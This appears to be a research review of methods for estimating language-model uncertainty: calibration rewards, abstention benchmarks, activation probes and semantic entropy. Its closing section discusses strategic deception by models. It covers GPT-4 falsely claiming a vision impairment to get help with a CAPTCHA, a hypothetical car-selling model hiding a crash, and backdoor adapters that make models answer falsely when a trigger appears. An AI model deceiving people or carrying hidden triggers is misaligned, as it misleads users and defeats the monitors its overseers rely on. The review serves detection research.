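| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

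On HotpotQA, RLCR lost about one point of accuracy but nearly eliminated the calibration error. The comparison with the plain correctness reward somewhat favors RLCR, because the model trained with that reward had not been trained to state a confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline, although it requires a second large model.

The results in mathematics were closer. RLCR matched the baseline's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10. But the classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other kinds of question from 50.9% to 43.8%.

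Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Prompting the baseline to do this analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. Removing the analysis from RLCR raised its error from 3 points to 9 but more than halved response length.

Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question on unfamiliar datasets, with the confidences adding up to more than 100%. They also report that calibration error on these datasets often remained high in absolute terms.

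### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score as the training reward. If the model states confidence q, the reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with limits that prevent an infinite penalty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of −0.61, while stating 99% gives −1.39.

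Damani and colleagues object that rewarding calibration alone could encourage deliberately wrong answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues guard against this by having the model answer first and treating that answer as fixed. Training then rewards only the choice of confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training, so the problem did not appear, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model.

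On TriviaQA, training Llama 3 8B this way reduced the calibration error from 34.6 points to 2.3 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Agreement among repeated samples gave a calibration error of 11.3 points and an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the model's activations had a slightly lower calibration error (1.9 points) but ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.82). On QAMPARI, where questions have several right answers, the calibration error fell from 53.2 points to 8.2.

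The researchers then tested the TriviaQA model on other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions the calibration error didn't improve (28.2 points before and 29.3 after), though the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues graded the TriviaQA answers by word overlap. The model may have partly learned to predict this grading method's mistakes, which would inflate its AUROC.

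Overconfidence seems to depend more on the choice of reward than on the use of reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), attribute overconfidence to methods that optimise a reward, including PPO and GRPO. But Rewarding Doubt improved calibration using PPO, and RLCR did so using GRPO.

### Supervised training and confidence for a reader

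Supervised methods need a target for each example instead of a reward. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem, and Kapoor and colleagues used a grade for each answer. Kapoor and colleagues reported that adjusting the model's internal features worked better than training a classifier on fixed ones, and that about a thousand graded examples were enough to beat their baselines. A hospital or law firm could manage to collect that many.

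Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that this approach separates the estimate from the answer, so the model doesn't learn to express doubt as it writes. The separation may not matter for a system that only has to pass doubtful cases to a person, but it matters more when someone reads the answer directly.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues define a text as well calibrated if someone who reads it can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning to reward such text. Suppose a model writes that a chemist "probably" studied in Leeds. If readers take this to mean 90% and such claims are right 60% of the time, the wording misleads them, whatever number the model might have stated. This approach suits paragraphs, where a separate percentage for every claim would be hard to read, but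 it depends on the readers used in training being similar to the eventual readers.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Some questions have no good answer, however much a model knows. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack essential details, and others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

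A team at Meta tested how well 20 models abstain. Results ranged from almost perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

Training for reasoning made two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, worse at abstaining. They abstained 24% less on average than versions without this training, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Allowing longer reasoning generally increased accuracy on answerable problems but reduced abstention further.

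A likely explanation is that this training uses problems with known answers and rewards only correct answers, so abstaining is never rewarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's internal states can indicate that a problem has no solution even when the model fails to abstain.

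A carefully written system prompt improved abstention in the Meta tests, so part of the problem is that models lack information about what users want. The results are limited because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The benchmark also provides little evidence about questions that have an answer the model lacks, which the threshold rule covers.

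### Labels and transfer

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and the method of Kapoor and colleagues all require graded answers, while semantic entropy does not. Grading is easy for arithmetic and trivia, where software can check the answer, but hard for legal advice or a research plan, where experts may disagree.

Training on graded answers can teach a model to be less confident in errors it makes every time. If training marks a popular myth as wrong, the model can learn to lower its confidence in that myth, even though all its sampled answers repeat it. It may also learn to recognise similar myths.

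The main doubt is whether stated confidence remains reliable outside the training tasks. Both RLCR and Rewarding Doubt were much less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. Commercial models have far more varied training, but this does not guarantee reliable confidence either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 case study of one narrow task involving authors' ages, found that the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models carried no useful information about whether their answers were right. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's confidence would therefore need its own graded cases, at least to check that the model is still calibrated on them.

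## Reading confidence from a model's internal activations

A hospital with graded cases can also use them to train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations instead of its words. A probe may pick up information about errors that the model's stated confidence leaves out. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway, but it requires access to them.

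### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, a developer chooses a layer of the model and a token in the text, for example the 20th of 32 layers and the last token of the answer. At that point the model's activations form a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The developer runs the model on several hundred questions, records the vector for each answer, and labels each answer right or wrong. They then fit a logistic regression:

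p(right) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until right answers tend to get probabilities near 1 and wrong answers near 0. For example, with only three activations, h might be (0.5, −1, 2) and w might be (1, 0.5, 0.8), with b = −0.4. The sum is 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. The developer must test the probe on questions that were not used to fit it or to choose the layer.

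A probe can do well on this test without detecting correctness. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about capital cities and gets 90% right, then answers 500 about the birth years of obscure botanists and gets 20% right. A probe that detects only the topic and marks every botanist question as doubtful has an AUROC of 0.85. Among the botanist questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't separate the birth years the model got right from those it got wrong.

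Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, suspected something similar in their own results. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would vary in meaning. With Llama 2 7B, the probes did this very well on BioASQ's life-science questions, even from the earliest layers. Many BioASQ questions need a yes or no, which leaves little room for variation, so a probe could do well just by detecting yes-or-no questions.

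### Supervised probes for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, designed their experiment to rule out topic as an explanation for their results. They expected a model to represent whether a statement is true because this helps it predict the text that follows. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a sentence saying that this is a misconception.

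They also explained how a model could represent a statement as false after writing it. A model can't take back a token, so it can commit to a plausible opening that is hard to finish correctly. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", but Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

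Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. Their classifier, SAPLMA, was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

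For OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, the classifier worked best on the 20th of the model's 32 layers, out of five layers tested. It was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. On the last layer, its average accuracy was only 64%. The same classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, so the wording alone revealed little.

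Prompting OPT-6.7B with three or five examples and asking whether a statement was true also gave 54%. The 17-point gap suggests that the activations contained information missing from the model's answers. But OPT-6.7B was poor at answering such questions, and the gap could be much smaller for a modern chatbot.

### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, which may not exist for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth using logic alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" (x⁺) and the other "No" (x⁻), exactly one of which is true.

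The method records the model's activations for both statements. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe has the same formula as before, but training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

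The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. A probe could minimize this term by always answering 50%, so the second term penalizes the smaller probability for being far from zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave higher accuracy.

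CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a logistic regression trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model (82.1% before and 83.8% after).

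Sebastian Farquhar, who had co-written *Semantic Uncertainty*, challenged the interpretation of these results with a team at Google. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't.

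The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They took film reviews, which the probes were meant to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them predicted the added word perfectly.

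In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies.

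Two simpler unsupervised methods also failed in the first two experiments but were mostly accurate in the third. One classifies statements by the direction in which the paired activations differ most, without using logical consistency. It often agreed with CCS, which suggests that consistency contributed little to the original results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

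Farquhar and colleagues planted most of these distractions deliberately, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the relevant information was still in the activations. They also acknowledged that a probe might have detected whether Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer, without representing her beliefs. The criticism is still serious for the intended use of CCS, because someone who applies it to questions with unknown answers can't check whether the probe has found the truth or another character's opinion.

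### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues, at OATML, replaced correctness labels with labels derived from the model's own answers. For each training question, they recorded the activations from one low-randomness answer and computed the discrete semantic entropy of ten other answers. They labelled each question "high" or "low" entropy, placing the cut-off so that entropies within each group were as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.6.

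A logistic regression probe trained on these labels predicts whether a new question has high semantic entropy. Training requires sampling repeated answers, but nobody has to grade them. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It can also make a prediction before the model answers, using the activations at the last token of the question, though slightly less accurately. Across models and datasets, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95.

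Kossen and colleagues compared how well errors are detected by entropy probes and by accuracy probes, which learn from right-or-wrong labels. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two did about equally well. Depending on the model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probes to 2.0 in favour of the accuracy probes. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy probes did better in most layers on three of the four datasets.

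The entropy probes did better on unfamiliar datasets. Kossen and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on all the datasets except one and tested them on the one left out. The entropy probes did better in every setting, by 2.2 to 10.5 points, but didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

One possible reason is that an accuracy probe learns which subjects the model is good at, as in the example of capitals and botanists, which doesn't help on a new dataset. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world. Noisy labels may have contributed too, since Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by word overlap.

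Accuracy probes are a reasonable choice when a developer has graded answers from the task where the probe will be used. They also have an advantage over semantic entropy probes on errors that the model repeats, because semantic entropy probes learn to label such errors as low-entropy. Cho and colleagues found that these probes failed on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### Probing the answer itself

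Most earlier probes used the last token of the question or of the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors by Mistral 7B Instruct. The last row uses the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens instead of a probe.

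| Signal | TriviaQA | Winobias (common-sense reasoning) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest raw score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The benefit of probing at the exact answer varied. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, moving the probe there from the last token raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83. Orgad and colleagues also used a language model to locate the answer within each response, which takes some extra computation. Still, the results show that a probe at the wrong token can make a model's activations look much less informative than they are.

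A long response contains many answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end and a system can flag it as soon as it appears.

To get training labels, the researchers asked models for long, detailed responses on subjects such as biology and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only some of them, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore rewards a probe if at least one token of an unsupported entity scores high, and penalises it if any token of a supported entity does.

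Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger version, in which they trained a LoRA adapter along with the probe. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual responses) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical responses) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

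HealthBench and MATH were not in the training data. Linear probes had a less consistent advantage with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the entropy of the token probabilities beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 to 0.92). The adapter can also change what the model writes, but penalizing departures from the original model's probabilities kept this change very small and only slightly weakened detection.

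The labels were imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

The LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented entities in LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In a report with 90 real entities and 10 invented ones, the probe would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine of the real ones, so more than half the warnings would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model and made it decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, the model also lost about half of its correct answers, which they consider impractical.

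### Whether probes transfer to new tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, but they rarely beat the raw scores of the answer's tokens, which need no training. This weakens the evidence for a general representation of truth. The comparison also favored the probes, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for probes that had the right direction but the wrong sign. Someone using a probe on a new task couldn't make that correction without labels.

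Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts from memory. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have separate representations of truth, each tied to a skill.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general representation. Suppose one pattern in the activations separates true from false statements on every subject, and another does so only for geography. A probe trained on geography will use both, and the second may mislead it on ethics. Training on both geography and ethics would favour the general pattern.

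The tests used Llama 3.3 70B and true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. But they almost entirely failed to detect answers the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUROC of about 0.55). They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements the unexpected ones. A probe trained on all these cases together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that case alone.

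The experiment supports the claim that a general direction exists, but finding it required labelled examples from every case, including those where the other probes had failed. It is also unclear how much the model uses this direction. When Ying and colleagues changed the activations along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers, but changing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

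Other recent tests show that transfer depends on what changes between training and use:

- **Mathematics:** In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker.
- **Reasoning:** *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes for successful reasoning states across 25 tasks. They beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings of tasks for each of two models, but the average AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.62 to 0.65 between different types.
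- **Medicine:** *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts in Medical QA* (2026) found that probes largely survived a change in the style of language but broke down between two collections of exam questions.
- **Documents:** *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one dataset of answers based on documents and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summarization, although the training data included summaries.
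- **General questions:** *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. Neither an ordinary linear probe nor its own method transferred reliably.

The medical result is the most worrying for a hospital. Two sets of exam questions are probably more like each other than like doctors' queries, so a probe's good score on one exam is weak evidence that it will work on the ward.

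### Doubt, falsehood or unfamiliar input

A probe that flags errors may be detecting that the model is uncertain and would answer differently if sampled again. It may also be detecting that a statement is false, even one the model would repeat every time, or that the input is unfamiliar, such as a name that rarely appeared in the training text. An invented birth year for an obscure botanist involves all three, so the usual tests don't show which one the probe has detected.

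Negated statements help show whether a classifier detects falsehood or unfamiliarity. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" link the same two names, which often appear together, but only the first statement is true. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. It may have learned to recognise familiar pairings.

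*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes a similar check on linear probes by Marks and Tegmark, who had reported directions for truth that transfer across datasets. It tests a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another, this classifier misjudged every statement that one number is smaller than another. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% of those statements right, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. On this pair of datasets, at least, the smaller model's probe had clearly not found a general direction for truth.

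Kossen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the same trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passages, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although it had been trained without such passages. The probe therefore responds to more than a question's topic or difficulty. But the passages reduced both errors and uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which of the two the probe detects.

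Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be right. Because all 30 answers are to the same question, its topic and difficulty cannot explain the choice. On some questions, the model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. In some groups of questions like these, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 points. A signal based only on how often the model gave each answer would have favored the common wrong one.

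They also trained probes to predict how a model's answers would vary, and found uncertainty much easier to detect than repeated error in these models. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half the samples, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, which still suggests that activations contain some information about repeated errors.

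Obeso and colleagues separated doubt from the other two by having one model read text that another had written. Probes on the reading model detected invented entities almost as well as they did in its own text, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. These probes can't depend on the writing model's doubt, because they have no access to its activations. They may respond to names that the reading model doesn't recognise. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it contained real facts that the smaller reading model had never learned.

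The entity probes detect more than unfamiliar names, since they also found errors in mathematics, where there are no names to recognise. But Obeso and colleagues warn that many factual errors link real entities incorrectly, as when a report credits a famous chemist with somebody else's discovery. Testing the probes on such errors, and on true statements about very obscure people, would show how far they depend on unfamiliar names. Cheang and colleagues, cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), conclude that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and not truthfulness.

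Correctness labels are also a problem because they record what people believe to be true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows. If a model has learned a myth as fact, its activations may represent the myth the same way as a true statement. A probe trained on human labels could still learn to flag some myths, as a model trained on graded answers can, but that gives little reason to expect it to detect new kinds of false belief.

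## Whether the signals survive a model that deceives on purpose

Uncertainty signals look for missing knowledge, but a model that deceives strategically may not be missing any.

The output alone often doesn't show whether a falsehood is a mistake or deliberate deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence instead. It may have seen negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief helps it achieve.

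Shi and colleagues call an output strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the output for that reason. In one of their examples, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment so that someone would help it with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs.

### What each signal assumes

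OATML excluded deliberate lies from its claims for semantic entropy, since a model can tell the same lie every time.

Take the model that is selling a car and has the crash report in its instructions. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been damaged, and a monitoring system samples ten answers. All ten say, in various wordings, that it has not. They form one cluster with a probability of 1:

SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0

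An honest model that admitted the crash ten times would also score zero. If every lie and every honest answer scored zero, the AUROC would be 0.5.

Semantic entropy can catch a lie if the model's story varies between samples. Suppose the buyer asks why the bonnet has new paint, and six sampled answers give sun damage as the reason while four give loose stones. The entropy is then 0.67, and the system might flag the answer. But an honest model that didn't know the reason could produce the same spread. The score measures how much the explanations vary, so a model with one prepared excuse would again score zero.

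Verbalized confidence is useful only if the model reports it sincerely. A model that lies in its answer can also claim to be 95% confident in it. Training for calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee sincerity when the model has another goal. P(True) has the same weakness, because it relies on the model's verdict on a proposed answer, which the model can also falsify. Asking for the verdict in a fresh prompt may help if that removes the model's reason to maintain the lie.

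A probe uses the model's activations, so it can work even when the model's report is insincere. But lying must leave a trace in the activations that resembles the examples in the probe's training data. Deception may be easier for a probe to detect than a learned misconception, since a lying model must represent the truth somewhere. But the truth probes of Ying and colleagues mostly failed when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, until the probes' training data included such cases.

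These methods also focus on false statements, but people can mislead with true ones. The car seller might say that the car passed its last inspection and leave out the crash. The model could sincerely report high confidence in that sentence, and a perfect truth probe would mark it as true. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All 50 test false statements, nine test omissions, and only three touch on misleading framing.

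### Separating a lie from a mistake

To study lies, researchers need to know what the model believes as well as what is true. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, separates the two. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes the lies in MASK as answers that contradict a separate estimate of the model's belief.

Suppose a drug trial failed. A researcher first asks a model plainly about the result, then asks again in a setting that gives it a reason to mislead, such as writing to investors. Four outcomes are possible:

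| Answer when asked plainly | Answer to investors | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The trial failed | The trial failed | Honest and correct |
| The trial failed | The trial succeeded | Lie |
| The trial succeeded | The trial succeeded | Honest mistake |
| The trial succeeded | The trial failed | Dishonest, though accurate |

An accuracy test would count a lie and an honest mistake as the same error. Comparing a model's answer with its belief separates them, but the estimate of belief also depends on the model's answers. If a model repeated the same false answer when its belief was being measured, this method would classify the lie as a mistake.

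### Measuring belief and commitment separately

A single confidence score can mix how likely a model thinks an answer is to be true with how firmly it would defend that answer. The two usually agree for an honest speaker, but a liar may firmly defend a claim they think is false. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for both in *Confidently Deceptive*.

After each answer, the model rated its belief (the chance that the answer was factually correct) and its commitment (its confidence in defending the answer if challenged). Each scale had ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers ("almost certainly incorrect" became 5%). When GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, wrote an article claiming that birds are government drones, it reported 5% belief and 65% commitment.

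The study used 100 ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios with conflicting motives or pressures from DeceptionBench, and 334 items from MASK. The main models were Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered under five system prompts. One was neutral, and one asked for a correct answer delivered persuasively. The other three asked for a false answer, stated plainly in one, in a way that seemed honest in another, and with maximum certainty in the third.

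GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each response as an attempt to mislead or not. It received the question, the model's reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but not the ratings of belief and commitment. The labels matched human judgements well (an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive responses), but three other language models agreed with GPT-5-Nano on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 responses.

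When the prompt asked for a false answer, average belief in the deceptive responses was between 5% and 12% for every model and benchmark. Commitment was higher and easier to change. On the dilemmas, asking Qwen for maximum certainty rather than an honest appearance raised its commitment from 44% to 85%, while its belief stayed between 5% and 7%.

Asad and colleagues call deception "emergent" when it occurs under the neutral or persuasive prompt, neither of which asks for a false answer. The next table shows average ratings under the neutral prompt for responses that GPT-5-Nano did and did not flag as deceptive. The last column gives the AUROC for using low belief to detect flagged responses, with both prompts combined.

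| Model and benchmark | Belief, not flagged | Belief, flagged | Commitment, not flagged | Commitment, flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 81% | 35% | 74% | 56% | 0.884 |
| Qwen, MASK | 71% | 26% | 63% | 46% | 0.864 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 80% | 58% | 63% | 61% | 0.716 |
| GLM, MASK | 75% | 26% | 64% | 57% | 0.825 |

Low belief was a better signal than low commitment, which had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.73. Low belief also beat P(True) in all four cases, though only barely for Qwen on MASK. With GPT-OSS, low belief scored only 0.60 and 0.68, but these figures are imprecise because the model produced few emergent deceptions. The paper's abstract gives the best result for emergent deception as 0.89, while its detailed results give 0.884.

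Commitment may matter more to the people who read the answers. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive responses without seeing the ratings, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they judged the response with higher commitment more likely to influence them. The responses also differed in wording and content, so commitment may not be the cause.

### How much the detection scores show

Low belief detected instructed deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99. This AUROC was calculated across all five prompts together, so a detector can score well by distinguishing prompts that ask for a lie from prompts that don't. For GPT-OSS, the 0.99 came from the dilemmas, where the model never misled under the neutral and persuasive prompts and almost always did under the others. Going by the published rates, a score based only on whether the prompt requested a false answer would also have reached about 0.99. Asad and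 colleagues acknowledge that differences between prompts may explain part of this result.

The results under the neutral and persuasive prompts are better evidence, but calling the deception "emergent" is an overstatement in some cases. In one DeceptionBench scenario, the model plays a salesperson with counterfeit luxury goods and has to say how it will make customers believe the goods are authentic. The scenario therefore requires deception, even though the system prompt contains no instruction to deceive.

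In the same example, it is unclear what "belief" measures. Qwen recommended describing the goods' luxurious appearance without naming a brand, then rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". Advice isn't literally true or false, so the rating may express disapproval. Such a rating could still help a monitoring system, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew a factual claim to be false.

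Asad and colleagues tested whether the models reported low belief only because they were repeating their instructions. They showed each model its earlier answer in a new conversation, with only the original question for context. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM gave the flagged answers an average belief of 16% to 56%, compared with 77% to 81% for the others. The models therefore still reported low belief in many deceptive answers when they had no instructions to repeat.

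But an honest model that makes a poor guess should also report low belief, so the signal can't separate lies from doubtful guesses by itself. In all four comparisons in the table, the gap between commitment and belief detected flagged responses less well than belief alone, though it might be expected to separate lies from guesses better, because someone who is guessing has little reason to defend the guess.

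### False answers that the model says it believes

The strongest evidence against relying on belief comes from models trained to answer falsely in response to a trigger. Asad and colleagues used adapters from Liars' Bench, a lie-detection benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. The adapters were trained to make models answer true/false questions incorrectly if the message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp.

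Asad and colleagues kept the six pairings of model and trigger in which the adapter worked as intended and the model reported its confidence. Average belief in the false answers ranged from 45% to 87%. Qwen2.5-72B with the first-name trigger reported 87% belief in its false answers and 89% in its correct ones. Using low belief to detect its false answers gave an AUROC of 0.53, and neither commitment nor token probability did better. In the other five pairings, the AUROC for low belief was between 0.62 and 0.85.

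One explanation is that training changed what the model treats as true when the trigger is present, in which case its confidence report is sincere but wrong. Another is that the model represents the correct answer but gives a false one, and misreports its confidence as well. We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right. Asad and colleagues write that the models behave as though they believe the false answers, and GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of the answers as deceptive. A person who relies on the answers would get no warning under either explanation.

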